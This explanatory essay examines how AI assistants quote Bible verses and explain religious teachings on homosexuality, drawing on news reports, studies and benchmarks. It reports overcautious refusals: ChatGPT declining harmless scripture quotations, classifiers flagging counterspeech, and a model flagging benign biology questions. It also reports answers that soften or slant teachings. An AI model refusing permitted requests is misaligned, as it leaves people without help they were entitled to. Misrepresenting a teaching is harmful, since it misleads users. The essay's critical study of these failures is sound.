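| Endorsing the teaching | Barred by default, but a user or operator can explicitly ask for a perspective (inferred) | Permitted if the user asks, though Claude may decline and should not volunteer a view (inferred) | Barred by default (inferred) | Unstated | Unstated |
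| Composing a sermon | Permitted if it demeans no one (inferred) | Permitted if it promotes no discriminatory practice and its likely harm does not outweigh its value (inferred) | Permitted if it neither dehumanizes people nor advocates discrimination (inferred) | Unstated | Unstated |
| Proofreading a user's sermon | Permitted if the edit adds no new hateful content (inferred) | Permitted (inferred) | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

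## Why would an assistant refuse to quote a Bible verse?

The published rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google apparently allow an assistant to quote any of the six passages, but users have complained since 2023 that ChatGPT won't. Several parts of a chatbot can stop a quotation, and some have nothing to do with morality, though these users usually assume that OpenAI finds the verses offensive.

### The reported refusals

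In 2023 a Reddit user claimed that OpenAI's content policy kept ChatGPT from reading out certain Bible passages, including Leviticus 18:22. A similar complaint spread in March 2026 with a video of ChatGPT's voice mode. In the video, ChatGPT reads from chapters 1 and 3 of Genesis, but every request for chapter 2 ends in an error. At one point it replies, "My guidelines won't let me talk about that." Some viewers concluded that someone was using AI to rewrite the Bible.

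The Christian Post's investigation, *No, ChatGPT isn't refusing to read Genesis 2 because of its content* (Giatti, 2026), describes both claims and a test from 11 May. It was published on 13 May, and Beliefnet (2026) republished it later that month. In the test, ChatGPT's voice mode refused to recite Genesis 2 or any other passage unless the reporter asked for the King James Version. It said it couldn't read the whole chapter "word for word due to copyright restrictions" and offered a summary. The King James Version dates from 1611 and is generally free to copy, while modern translations such as the New International Version are still in copyright.

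This result points to copyright handling. Someone who wanted to suppress the Bible's teaching on sex would have no reason to allow the King James Version, which also calls the act in Leviticus 18:22 an "abomination", or to block passages on every other subject. The video also counts against moral censorship, because ChatGPT agreed to read Genesis 1, the chapter in which God creates humans "male and female" (1:27).

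But copyright doesn't explain the video very well. If ChatGPT was reading from one modern translation, chapters 1 and 3 should have caused the same trouble as chapter 2. ChatGPT also didn't mention copyright when it refused. A filter for nakedness is an unlikely cause too, because chapter 3 mentions the nakedness of Adam and Eve three times, while chapter 2 mentions it only at the end. Users had complained in 2024 about the sentence ChatGPT used to refuse, in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum called *My guidelines wont let me talk about that/ BUG*. The sentence interrupted conversations about coding, physics and Spanish, and the person who started the thread heard it in a different voice from the assistant's. The video may therefore show a malfunction that had nothing to do with Genesis.

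The test is even weaker evidence about refusals to quote Leviticus 18:22. Giatti doesn't report asking for that verse, and a limit on reading out whole chapters wouldn't easily explain why an assistant withheld one sentence. A moral refusal was also more plausible in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT's guidelines at the time required it to decline content that promotes hate based on a protected characteristic, and listed homosexuality as a "culture war" topic. An overcautious model could have refused the verse because of those guidelines, though a Reddit post is weak evidence that one did.

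The Christian Post ran an informal test of one product and did not say how many times it repeated each request, which matters because chatbots can answer the same request differently each time. OpenAI has since changed the product, introducing new default voice models on 8 July (*GPT-Live System Card*, 2026). The test is good evidence of how ChatGPT's voice mode handled copyright that week, but not of how assistants treat verses on homosexuality.

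In *ChatGPT is not your friend (if you're a Christian)*, the Christian blogger Prata (2025) gives better evidence of moral filtering. She asked ChatGPT for posters saying that homosexuality is a sin and that Leviticus 18:22 condemns it. ChatGPT refused, and several of her messages disappeared from the conversation. ChatGPT then made posters condemning adultery and pornography. Copyright can't explain this difference, since she had written the slogans herself.

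Prata did not ask for the verse itself, though. She says one slogan, in which God "declares homosexuality an abomination", is literally what the verse says, but Leviticus 18:22 condemns an act and has no word for homosexuality. Making the poster was therefore closer to composing than to quoting. ChatGPT did treat homosexuality and adultery differently, as she says, although Leviticus 20 prescribes death for both adultery and sex between men. OpenAI could answer that sexual orientation is a protected characteristic and adultery isn't. That is a reasonable ground for refusing a slogan about gay people, but not for withholding the words of Leviticus.

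### What can block a quotation

A model may refuse because its developer trained it to. After initial training on a large body of text, the developer trains the model further on examples of good and bad answers. If these include refusals to reproduce copyrighted works, the model tends to refuse similar requests. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o, an earlier model with a voice mode, to refuse requests for copyrighted content. OpenAI's first Model Spec also had a rule about respecting creators. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the rule's two examples as reproducing song lyrics and a paywalled article. A chapter of a modern Bible resembles these examples much more than a single verse does.

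A refusal on copyright grounds can go further than the law requires. Android Authority's *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (2026) found that ChatGPT wouldn't imitate Stephen King's style but would imitate Shakespeare's, although American copyright law generally doesn't protect a style. A model that refuses to imitate living novelists could easily refuse lawful quotations from a recent Bible translation too.

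Developers also run moderation classifiers, which are separate programs that sort text into categories such as hate and violence. GPT-4o's voice mode ran a classifier on a transcript of the user's speech and blocked the reply if the transcript contained erotic or violent language. It also checked a transcript of the model's own speech and blocked certain high-severity categories. Leviticus 20:13 prescribes death, so a user who read it aloud to ask about it could have triggered the block even if the model would otherwise have answered.

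Another GPT-4o classifier checked the sound of the reply, to stop the model from drifting out of its preset voice. About one in 25 of its alarms in English was false, and OpenAI said the classifier cut off more conversations than necessary in other languages. This might explain why so many of the complaints on the forum came from language learners. A system like this can also interrupt a Bible reading because of how the voice sounds, regardless of the words.

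A copyright filter checks the assistant's output, commonly by comparing it with stored copies of protected works and blocking it when a long enough run of words matches. Such a filter would catch a chapter of the New International Version but let the King James Version through if the developer had left older works out of the comparison. OpenAI said in 2024 that it had adapted some of its text filters to spoken conversations, but it didn't explain how they worked. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) describes OpenAI's classifiers as able to "block or rephrase" outputs, so a user who asked for a verse might sometimes receive a paraphrase.

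Users can't see which of these mechanisms caused a refusal, but each tends to leave different signs. The table lists likely signs and a check for each.

| Mechanism | What the user is likely to notice | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | An explanation in the assistant's usual voice, often with an offer to summarize | Reword the request or give a reason for it |
| Moderation classifier | A stock phrase, a warning notice, a different voice or a deleted message | Ask for a verse of similar length on a harmless subject |
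| Copyright filter | A long passage that stops partway | Ask for one verse, or for the King James Version |

Judging by these signs, the Christian Post probably got a copyright refusal that the model had been trained to give. The deletion of Prata's messages suggests that a moderation classifier was involved, since a model can't normally remove what the user typed.

The assistant's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the model generates it in the same way as any other text and may have no record of what a separate filter did. The user who started the forum thread said the assistant apologized for a bug and moved on, but that explanation could have been a guess. A notice from the system itself is more reliable. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's model was attaching a notice to harmless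 biology questions. The notice said that safeguards had flagged the message and that Anthropic had made them "intentionally broad".

To tell whether copyright or a moral objection is behind a refusal, a user could ask for Leviticus 18:22 and for Leviticus 19:18, which commands love of one's neighbour, in both the King James Version and a modern translation. If the assistant withholds only the modern versions of the two verses, the cause is probably copyright. If it withholds 18:22 in both translations but quotes 19:18, the cause is probably what the verse says. The user should repeat each request in several new conversations, because one refusal could be chance. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice*, users can also type messages during a spoken conversation. If the typed request succeeds and the spoken one keeps failing, the audio checks are the most likely cause.

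These checks are worthwhile because enforcing a rule with no moral purpose can look like hostility to religion. In a case from the *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a collection of users' complaints, ChatGPT declined to name the figure in a famous religious artwork because it wouldn't "identify real people".

### Can models tell a quotation from hate speech?

A moderation classifier can wrongly flag scripture if it responds to harsh words regardless of why someone repeated them. HateCheck, a 2021 set of tests for hate speech detectors, has two groups of cases that test for this problem. In one, the writer denounces a hateful statement by quoting it, and in the other by referring to it directly. A detector passes only if it labels these texts as not hateful.

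In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could distinguish use from mention. They collected pairs of texts, each with a hateful or false statement and a reply that rejected it. In one pair, the statement is that Jews are born greedy, and the reply repeats these words and traces the charge to medieval stereotypes. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.44 words.

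The researchers asked three OpenAI models whether each text used the harmful language or only mentioned it. GPT-4 had the lowest average error, but it mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation. It mistook use for mention in about 4% of the texts in each group.

They then asked the models and some older moderation tools whether each text was hate speech. GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of the replies hateful and GPT-3.5 Turbo 11.1%. Perspective, a widely used moderation tool, did worse. Its score for attacks on identity flagged 21% of the replies and missed a third of the real hate speech. A platform that removed everything these systems flagged would delete many posts by people arguing against hatred.

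Assistants seem to refuse partly because they confuse mentioning a statement (quoting it) with using it (asserting it). GPT-4 wrongly labelled 15.8% of the replies as harmful when it had also mistaken mention for use, compared with 4.5% when it had got that distinction right. Some texts may be hard to classify in both respects, so the comparison doesn't prove that one mistake caused the other.

GPT-4 flagged replies that defended LGBT people less often than replies that defended Jews (2.2% against 12.2%). Among replies to hate speech, it flagged 28.6% of those with quotation marks and 7.2% of the rest, perhaps because people who quote word for word repeat harsher language. The percentages imply that only about seven of the replies to hate speech contained quotation marks, and the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A similar difference for misinformation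 was statistically significant.

Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors without retraining the model. They gave GPT-4 a definition of the distinction and some worked examples, told it that mentioning hateful language does not make a text hateful, and asked it to reason step by step. The share of replies it wrongly called hateful fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 77.6%. For misinformation, the share wrongly flagged fell from 10.2% to 4.2%. The examples and the instruction each helped on their own, but combining them helped most.

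The study applies most directly to an affirming pastor who quotes Romans 1 to reject the traditional reading of it. Wrongly blocking a text like his could do real harm. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2026) compared newcomers in 104 hateful Reddit forums. Those who posted hate speech were less likely to keep posting there if someone replied with an objection.

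Gligorić and colleagues treat the replies in their study as harmless by definition because they oppose hate, but this argument doesn't cover a believer who quotes Leviticus with approval. When someone requests a verse without comment, the request doesn't show what they think of it. In the misinformation tests, the models made fewer mistakes when the writer's disagreement was strong and obvious. A classifier could therefore do worse on a verse alone than on the replies in this study, but these figures don't give an error rate for scripture.

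The figures are also old, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and much more capable models have replaced it. Two 2026 papers that cite the 2024 study address related problems. *Policy Over Purpose* audits how language models moderate slurs that the targeted groups have reclaimed, and *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* examines moderation under an explicit criterion. Neither tests whether assistants will quote the Bible. The notices on Claude Fable 5 show that a highly capable model can still come with safeguards that flag harmless requests.

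An over-refusal benchmark measures the problem more directly by giving a model harmless requests that look harmful and counting how many it declines. For this subject, it would need to include exact verses in several translations, along with requests from believers and critics. A low refusal rate over thousands of general prompts could hide a high rate on Leviticus 20:13.

### The case for quoting on request

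Anyone can find these verses online in seconds, so refusing to quote them prevents very little harm. That argument isn't enough by itself, since racist pamphlets are easy to find too, but it is stronger for the Bible because so many people have legitimate reasons to want the exact words. A believer may want to pray or study with them, and a critic may want to hold a church to what its scripture says. A scholar comparing translations of 1 Corinthians 6:9 can't work from a paraphrase. A gay person who has just heard that the Bible condemns them may want to check whether it does.

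Withholding the words can also misinform people. When the Christian Post's reporter asked for Genesis 2, the voice mode offered him a summary. A summary of Leviticus 18:22 could easily be "the Bible condemns homosexuality", which turns a prohibition of an act between men into a judgement about a modern category that includes women. A gentler summary might omit the word "abomination". Reciting Leviticus 18 without verse 22 would be worse, because the reader couldn't tell that anything was missing.

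A copyright rule can distort the verses too. If an assistant quotes only translations that are out of copyright, a reader who asks for 1 Corinthians 6:9 will get "abusers of themselves with mankind" from the King James Version and won't see the word "homosexuals" or the NRSVue's footnote about the Greek. The rule has no moral purpose, but it affects whether the verse seems to name gay people. A single verse is such a small part of a translation that copyright is a poor reason to withhold it.

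The argument depends on accurate quotation, which a language model can't guarantee when it works from memory. Fox News reports that Christian scholars and columnists have noted how well ChatGPT imitates the sound of the Gospels. A user who wants the real text could mistake an imitation for it. An assistant should look the verse up if it can, and name the translation and reference so that the user can check the words.

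The main objection to quoting these verses is that the words can still hurt people. A gay reader may find Leviticus 20:13 painful in any setting, and someone looking for verses to harass a person with can get them faster from an assistant than by searching alone. The risk of harassment is a good reason to decline requests that show a plan to harass, but most people who ask for a verse give no sign of one, and the risk doesn't justify refusing them.

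### Hard cases

Leviticus 20:13 is the hardest of the six passages to quote alone because it orders people to kill. If the user asks for it by chapter and verse, the assistant should quote it, since both a student of ancient law and an appalled critic need the actual wording. If the user instead asks what the Bible says should happen to gay people, quoting only this verse would imply that it settles the question for Jews and Christians today. An accurate answer would quote the verse and add that none of the Christian statements described earlier calls for punishment.

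Suppose a user writes, "Give me Leviticus 20:13 to text to Daniel at work, he's gay." The assistant should decline to prepare the message, because Daniel would receive what looks like a death threat. Calling it "just a quotation" doesn't make it acceptable, since the sender would be using the verse to say something to Daniel. Gligorić and colleagues warn that people can use mentioned language to hide what they mean. Courts have faced a related problem in prosecutions over quoted verses.

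A request that names a gay recipient isn't always abusive. If Daniel has asked his brother where the Bible mentions homosexuality, the brother can send him all six references. A mother who wants to send Romans 1 to her gay son is a harder case. She may be acting out of love and fear for his soul. Since she is neither threatening nor insulting him, the assistant could give her the verses and mention that he may read them as a rejection. Another assistant might reasonably suggest that she talk to him first, but refusing to show her a passage from her own Bible would be hard to defend.

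A rule about targeted messages stops only people who reveal their purpose. Someone who wants to frighten Daniel can ask for the verse without saying why, then text it to him. The rule is still worth having because it keeps the assistant from knowingly helping, but it doesn't give Daniel much protection.

The case for quoting a verse on request doesn't extend to verses nobody asked for. If two men ask for help planning their wedding and the assistant adds Leviticus 18:22, it has chosen to bring up a condemnation of their relationship. Even as a quotation, this isn't neutral, because choosing the verse implies that it applies to the couple. Quoting it would be different if they had asked which passages their relatives might bring up, or if they used a Bible app that sends every subscriber the next chapter each morning. The app would eventually reach Leviticus 18, and skipping a verse for gay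 subscribers would give them a different text from other subscribers.

### Should the verse come with criticism?

An assistant that criticized Romans 1 would be taking sides among Christians, so OpenAI's propaganda example is a poor guide to that passage. The example fits Leviticus 20:13 better, since nearly all believers and nonbelievers can agree that the state should not execute gay men.

Criticizing verses is also hard to do consistently. An assistant that criticizes Leviticus 18:22 but quotes the Bible's instructions to slaves without comment singles out one subject, and if it criticizes verses in the Qur'an but not similar ones in the Bible, or the reverse, it singles out one religion. Criticizing every verse that offends a modern reader would avoid this unfairness, but a user who asked for a long passage would get one repeatedly interrupted by commentary.

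Supporters of framing reasonably worry that a reader who sees the verse alone will take it as a religion's whole teaching. Factual context can help that reader without criticizing the text. Study Bibles already print notes about disputed words, and an assistant that quotes "homosexuals" in 1 Corinthians 6:9 could add a sentence saying that other translations differ. For Leviticus 20:13, it could note that the verse comes from an ancient law code that also prescribes death for adultery. A traditional pastor and an affirming one could both accept these notes.

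Sometimes a user gives the assistant a reason to do more than quote the verse. If a sixteen-year-old asks for Leviticus 20:13 and adds that someone at church read it to them, the assistant should quote it and then ask whether the teenager is safe. The assistant asks because of what the teenager said about their own life, and it can do so without taking a position on Leviticus.

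## Can an assistant explain the teaching without taking a side?

An assistant can favour one side when it explains a teaching, even without stating an opinion, because it has to choose which parts to mention. This is easy to miss because explaining looks nearly as safe as quoting, and the rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google seem to permit both.

A good explanation describes the teaching in a way that people who hold it would recognize as their own. It also reports the real disagreement within the tradition, and it doesn't recommend the teaching or rebut it.

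Paul Martens, an ethicist at Baylor University, wants to test whether AI models "fairly and accurately reflect our lived traditions", as he says in Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* (2026). Loyal members of a tradition shouldn't be the only judges of that, though. A gay Catholic who left the Church over this teaching knows it well, and an account that both she and her former bishop accept is probably accurate.

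An assistant reporting a disagreement should say who disagrees, and about what. "Catholics disagree about homosexuality" is true, but it leaves out that the Catechism supports one side. Fide AI, a research initiative on AI and faith, proposes separating creedal claims, disagreements specific to a tradition, and pastoral application. Under that scheme, two priests may counsel a gay parishioner differently without disagreeing about doctrine. *Sacred or Synthetic?* (Atif, Askarbekuly and colleagues, 2025) similarly tested whether models could give the ruling of a particular school of Islamic law, instead of asking for "the" Muslim ruling, and found that every model did worse in Arabic.

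A single verb can determine whether an explanation endorses or disputes the teaching. "The Church reminds us that gay sex is wrong" presupposes that it is wrong, while "the Church claims" hints that it isn't. "Teaches" and "holds" report the Church's position without implying either.

### One question, three answers

Suppose a user asks, "What does the Catholic Church teach about homosexuality?" A faithful answer can be short:

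> The Catholic Church teaches that sexual acts between people of the same sex are always wrong. It holds that sex belongs in a marriage between a man and a woman and must be open to new life. The Catechism calls the acts "intrinsically disordered" and the inclination "objectively disordered", though it does not call the inclination a sin. It tells Catholics to treat gay people with respect and without unjust discrimination, and calls gay people to chastity. Some Catholics, including theologians, want the Church to change this teaching, but it remains official.

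A bishop and a campaigner for change could both accept this. It gives the Church's reason, so the prohibition doesn't look arbitrary, and it keeps the phrase about the inclination, which a tactful writer might want to drop. It also mentions the dissenters without giving them the same standing as the Catechism. It would be better with a sentence explaining that "disordered" in Catholic moral theology means that a desire or act isn't directed to its proper end, because many readers will take it for a psychiatric term.

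A softened answer might read:

> The Catholic Church teaches that gay people have the same dignity as everyone else and deserve respect, compassion and sensitivity. It opposes unjust discrimination against them and calls them, like all Catholics, to live chastely. Catholics today hold a range of views on same-sex relationships.

This answer is misleading, though every sentence in it is defensible. A married Catholic can live chastely and have sex, while the Church asks a gay Catholic to abstain for life, so "like all Catholics" hides the main point. A man deciding whether to tell his priest about his boyfriend could badly misjudge how the conversation would go. The answer also fails Catholics who want the teaching changed, because it leaves out what they object to.

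An answer that softens the teaching by leaving parts out would pass a check that looked only for false statements. The interfaith institute ICJS has human evaluators judge, yes or no, whether assistants' answers about religion are factually accurate, and is considering also asking them what an answer omitted. On this subject, asking about omissions would reveal more problems than asking about accuracy.

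The third version gives the faithful answer in full and then continues:

> However, many people find this teaching outdated and harmful. Medical organizations do not consider homosexuality a disorder, and modern scholars have shown that the Bible does not condemn loving same-sex relationships.

The user didn't ask for this. The remark about medicine is true, but it rebuts a claim the Catechism doesn't make. "Have shown" presents the affirming reading as settled, when scholars still dispute even the meaning of *arsenokoitai*. "Many people find" lets the assistant give its own verdict while appearing to report other people's. If the user had asked for objections to the teaching, most of this material would belong in the answer, with the scholars' claim reworded as an argument.

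An assistant can make the opposite mistake by adding that the Church's teaching "offers a beautiful vision of human love". A Catholic school might want its own app to talk like that, and could openly set it up to do so. But a general assistant that says this unasked is recommending the teaching, which is no more neutral than rebutting it.

### Do assistants leave religion out?

The published studies don't put this question about Catholic teaching to assistants. They examine related behaviour, beginning with whether assistants bring up religion at all.

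In *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation*, Wingate, Carty and colleagues (2026) use the term "omissive bias" for an assistant's failure to mention religion where people would expect it. Most of them belong to a consortium of researchers at Baylor, Brigham Young, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities, which released the AllFaith Benchmark in May 2026. To build the part of the benchmark that covers omissive bias, they extracted about 1.2 million candidate questions from real ChatGPT conversations, filtered them down to 205, and added 138 from religious and academic contributors. They then asked 1,125 American adults to rate ten questions each, from 1 to 5, on how much they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders.

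The final benchmark has 150 questions, such as "How can I find my meaning in life?" and "Is it okay for friends to lie to each other?" The researchers asked 27 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each question once, and a Gemini model graded the answers. Any mention of a religion, religious practice or religious leader earned full credit, but the models averaged 0.084 on a scale from 0 to 1.

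Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* reports that the people surveyed expected religion in answers about grief 59% of the time, and models included it 16% of the time. The figures were 55% and 10% for family, parenting and forgiveness, and 45% and 5% for personal ethics.

These gaps are real, but they overstate how often assistants disappoint people. Wingate and colleagues kept the 150 of 343 questions on which expectations and models' behaviour differed most. Their survey also asked about questions that might come up "between two ordinary people", not questions for a chatbot. Someone may expect a friend to mention God without wanting the friend or ChatGPT to do so.

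The consortium's most quoted conclusion is less well supported. Wingate and colleagues argue that models treat religion as a philosophical topic, mentioning it for abstract questions about meaning and death but seldom for practical troubles such as grief. However, their results section lists grief among the themes where models mentioned religion more often, which agrees with the Axios figures. Deseret News' *Studies find religious bias in AI models* (2026) gives just 3% for existential and metaphysical questions, so these numbers suggest the opposite pattern.

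AllFaith provides little evidence about how assistants explain teachings on homosexuality. Seventeen of its questions concern love, marriage and sexuality, and the published example from this group is about saving a marriage after infidelity. The researchers told contributors to avoid religious terms, including "sin", "scripture" and "Bible", and filtered out questions that used them, so "Is homosexuality a sin?" could not have been included.

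The score also doesn't depend on what an answer says about religion. If a gay teenager asked how to come out to his parents, one assistant might suggest talking to an affirming minister and another might warn him that the Bible forbids his relationships. Both answers would get full marks. The consortium's slides for the G20 Interfaith Forum (CEFE-AI, 2026) show a long answer about happiness that earned a perfect score because it referred to Buddhism.

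The slides also list ways AI could deal with religion. One is to represent it fairly to non-religious people, which describes explaining well. Another is to "amplify the good in religion", which sounds more like promotion and might well lead an assistant to give the softened answer about Catholicism. An interviewer at Sinai and Synapses who spoke with Wingate thinks the consortium approaches religions as special interests seeking better treatment in a secular society. That is a fair aim for religious universities, but a user who wants to know what a church teaches also needs the unwelcome parts.

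Newer models may not solve the problem. The consortium has tested models on 1,300 questions about the history and doctrine of the Latter-day Saints and reports that accuracy doesn't rise steadily from one version to the next. A researcher told Deseret News that new versions seem to get worse at first, though the consortium had not yet published that finding.

### The studies in Broadview

*Is AI really neutral about religion?* (Brown, 2026), published in the Canadian magazine Broadview in September 2026, describes two studies of religious bias in AI. It rightly presents them as pointing to different problems, but they aren't independent of AllFaith. One is the paper by Wingate and colleagues. The other, on religious conversion, comes from the same consortium, shares five of its six researchers with that paper and has its data in the AllFaith Benchmark. Counting the Broadview studies separately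 from AllFaith would therefore count the same work twice. Neither study had been peer reviewed when Brown wrote.

*When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith* (Israelsen, Carty and colleagues, 2026), the conversion study, adds a useful method. A simulated user told each of 20 models that, after a lifetime in one religion, the user now felt drawn to another. The study tested every pairing of 14 religions and non-religious positions in both directions, such as a Hindu considering Catholicism and a Catholic considering Hinduism. GPT-5.4 scored the 3,640 answers from 1 (strongly discouraging) to 7 (strongly encouraging). Six people scored a sample of 28 answers, and GPT-5.4's scores were within one point of their consensus 88% of the time.

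The models' answers contained no open appeals to convert, but on average they favoured joining Catholicism, Sikhism and the Bahá'í Faith over leaving them. The pattern was reversed for atheism, agnosticism and the Jehovah's Witnesses. An assistant can therefore sound even-handed in every answer and still steer people, and nobody would notice without comparing the answers in pairs.

The prompts never mentioned sexuality, but Catholicism did well and atheism did badly, so the results show no sign that models treat a faith worse for condemning gay sex. Israelsen and colleagues ask only that a model treat both directions of conversion alike, and take no position on whether it should encourage or discourage converts. The same standard of equal treatment would suit explanations of religious teaching.

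### When one reading stands for all

In *AI, Bible Apps and Theological Bias*, British researchers Kurlberg, Schwáb and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite of omission. They ran the pilot study for the Bible Society, a Christian charity, with the Cambridge Centre for Chinese Theology. Christian Today's *Concerns raised over theological bias in AI Bible chatbots* lists five chatbots: ChatGPT, Bible GPT, Cross Talk, Biblia Chat and Bible Chat. Other accounts refer to four apps, perhaps because ChatGPT isn't a Bible app.

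Creighton (2026), in *Bible Society backs testing of chatbots on scripture*, reports that the researchers asked six questions on which Christians may disagree, three about biblical theology and three about particular verses. They disguised their location so that they would appear to be in different countries. They graded the chatbots' answers on criteria such as attention to the author's intent and the use of one part of scripture to interpret another.

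In the study, the chatbots leaned clearly towards evangelical theology, mostly of an American kind. They often presented one reading of the Bible as definitive and seldom mentioned readings based on sacraments, symbolism or church tradition. A reader who doesn't already know these alternatives can't tell that the chatbots have left out a disagreement.

This is also the only one of these projects with a reported finding about sexuality. Rees Green writes in *Chatbots have ‘evangelical’ bias, says Bible Society* that the chatbots tended to take a conservative approach to it. None of the three questions she quotes mentions homosexuality, but at least one passage probably raised the subject, because ChatGPT ended one answer by offering to talk with anyone "wrestling with how to reconcile faith, identity, or relationships".

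Six questions are far too few to show how these products usually treat homosexuality. A contrary anecdote comes from Movieguide's *Christian AI App Strays From Biblical Teachings*, which complains that an app that imitates Jesus gave answers on homosexuality that depart from scripture. The Bible Society also has an interest in the result because it is developing its own AI Bible tool.

The pastor John Stevens, writing in Premier Christianity, is less troubled by an evangelical bias than by its being American and by users seeing only one tradition. He thinks an evangelical bias may lead many people to a better understanding of scripture. His reaction shows a weakness in judging an answer only by whether believers recognize their own view in it. An evangelical who asks one of these apps about Romans 1 will probably find the answer familiar, but he can't tell from that whether a Catholic or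 an affirming Christian got a fair account.

### Grading by a creed

The Gospel Coalition's *AI Christian Benchmark*, released in September 2025, is openly evangelical. Seven Christian scholars graded the free versions of seven AI platforms on their answers to seven common searches, including "Who is Jesus?" and "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" A score of 65 or more meant an answer broadly reflected the Nicene Creed, a fourth-century statement of belief that most churches share. A score of 80 or more meant it also reflected The Gospel Coalition's own foundation documents and similar Protestant confessions.

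The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 ranked first and Meta's Llama last. ChatGPT and Gemini lost marks for giving Muslim, Jewish and sceptical views of Jesus about as much space as the Christian one, which the report calls an "all sides" approach.

Whether that deserves a low mark depends on the question. An assistant that simply answered yes to "Did Jesus rise from the dead?" would be endorsing a religious claim, not explaining what Christians believe, and that would conflict with OpenAI's default of neutrality on contested questions. The scholars have a much better case for wanting a Christian answer to "What is the gospel?", because it asks about a Christian idea. The average score on that question was 66, the highest of the seven.

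According to Religion Unplugged's *Human Influence Can Shape AI Responses to Theological Questions*, the report says that models' answers to questions about transgender people reflect the outlook of Silicon Valley. The benchmark's scores can't support that remark, because none of the seven prompts concerned sexuality.

The Gospel Coalition also believes that companies cause the hedging on purpose. Its evidence is that the platforms use similar technology but give very different answers, and that some of them repeatedly open answers with the same sentence. Language models repeat stock phrases that nobody scripted, so the repetition proves little. Wingate and colleagues lean towards thinking that the omissions they found are accidental, because the published rules of OpenAI and Anthropic hardly mention religion. Neither group tested its explanation.

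| Project | Graded by | Supported or published by | Questions on sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllFaith, everyday questions (Wingate and colleagues) | A Gemini model | B. H. Roberts Foundation and Simmons Research Endowment | 17 on love, marriage and sexuality, none in religious terms |
| AllFaith, conversion (Israelsen and colleagues) | GPT-5.4, checked by six people | The same consortium and funders | None |
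| Bible Society pilot (Kurlberg and colleagues) | Academics and theologians | Bible Society | Probably at least one of six |
| AI Christian Benchmark (The Gospel Coalition) | Seven Christian scholars | The Gospel Coalition | None |

Josh Coates, who directs the B. H. Roberts Foundation, is one of the researchers on both AllFaith papers. Of the 150 everyday questions, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials, three from Catholic contributors and none from a Muslim organization. This imbalance affects which everyday questions the benchmark treats as having a religious side, though it doesn't make the counts wrong.

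### How can religion be both missing and one-sided?

The AllFaith and Bible Society findings are compatible because the researchers asked different things of mostly different products. Wingate and colleagues asked general models questions with no religious wording and gave them no standing instructions. The Bible Society's researchers asked questions about the Bible, mostly of specialized apps. Developers trained some of those apps on a particular tradition's material, such as the non-denominational evangelical Bible studies used for BibleGPT.

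ChatGPT could show both faults with the same user, leaving out religion when it matters to her and then giving too narrow an account of it. A young woman might ask how to tell her parents that she has a girlfriend and get advice that never mentions their mosque or church, although their faith is what she fears. If she then asked what the Bible says about two women together, she might get one reading of Romans 1 stated as fact.

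The Gospel Coalition's complaint is harder to reconcile with the Bible Society's, since both concern direct questions about Christianity, yet one is that ChatGPT gives too many sides and the other is that it gives too few. The complaints are probably about different kinds of sides. An answer to "Who is Jesus?" can list Muslim, Jewish and secular views and still describe the Christian view in purely evangelical terms. A similar answer about homosexuality would give Christianity, Islam and Judaism a paragraph each without mentioning that believers within each religion disagree. It would look balanced but omit the dispute that the user most needs to know about.

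Graders' own positions also affect what they notice in an answer. Evangelical scholars notice when it dilutes the creed, while academics looking for a range of Christian traditions see when it includes only one, and both groups may be right about what they saw.

### Which readings, and how much of each?

A deeper objection to explaining without taking a side is that even an assistant that states every reading accurately has to decide which ones to include, which comes first and how many sentences each gets. Those decisions reflect a judgment about which readings deserve attention. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion at Dalhousie University, told Brown that "there is no neutral activity online when it comes to AI", and the Bible Society's researchers say the same about theology.

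The objection is correct, but some judgments are easier to defend than others. An assistant could decide how much space to give each reading based on how many believers hold it, how scholars are split, or which tradition the user named.

An assistant could give each view space in proportion to its adherents. If it counts churches by membership, the traditional teaching gets most of the space, because the churches that hold it have far more members worldwide than those that affirm same-sex relationships. This corrects a bias towards views that are common only among people who write online in English. But counting members' own opinions could give a very different result in a country where many Catholics reject the Catechism on this point. The assistant would also have to choose between counting adherents in the user's country and counting them worldwide.

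A reading's popularity is also a poor guide to what a text means. Giving each view space in proportion to its number of supporters would leave affirming Muslim writers such as Kugle with a few words or none. That might reflect their numbers accurately, but a gay Muslim who asks how Muslims read the story of Lot may not learn that such writers exist.

Presenting each view in proportion to its scholarly support works well for questions of language and history. On *arsenokoitai*, the assistant would say that the meaning is still disputed and give the arguments from Leviticus and from usage. Some pastors seem to want this. Christian Today's *Most pastors wary of AI misinterpreting Scripture, polling finds* reports that 32% of American Protestant pastors polled by Barna Group said AI should cite scholarly disagreements and identify the sources behind them.

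But scholars of Greek don't decide what the Catholic Church teaches, so an assistant would be wrong to describe Catholic doctrine as uncertain because they dispute a noun. The assistant also has to decide who counts as a scholar. The Gospel Coalition's seven graders include professors of the New Testament and of theology, and a panel from a secular university might divide very differently on Romans 1. The signatories of "Navigating Differences" regard the relevant scholars as those whose consensus makes the prohibition binding, so judging by scholarly agreement would leave the question open for Paul's letters but settle it for Sunni Islam.

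An assistant can answer from the tradition the user named, as The Gospel Coalition recommends. It wants assistants to answer a question about a religion from the consensus of its adherents, then ask whether the user wanted another tradition's view. It reports that every platform can score full marks if the user asks for an answer consistent with the Nicene Creed and a particular tradition, which suggests that the models already have the information and need only a clear request.

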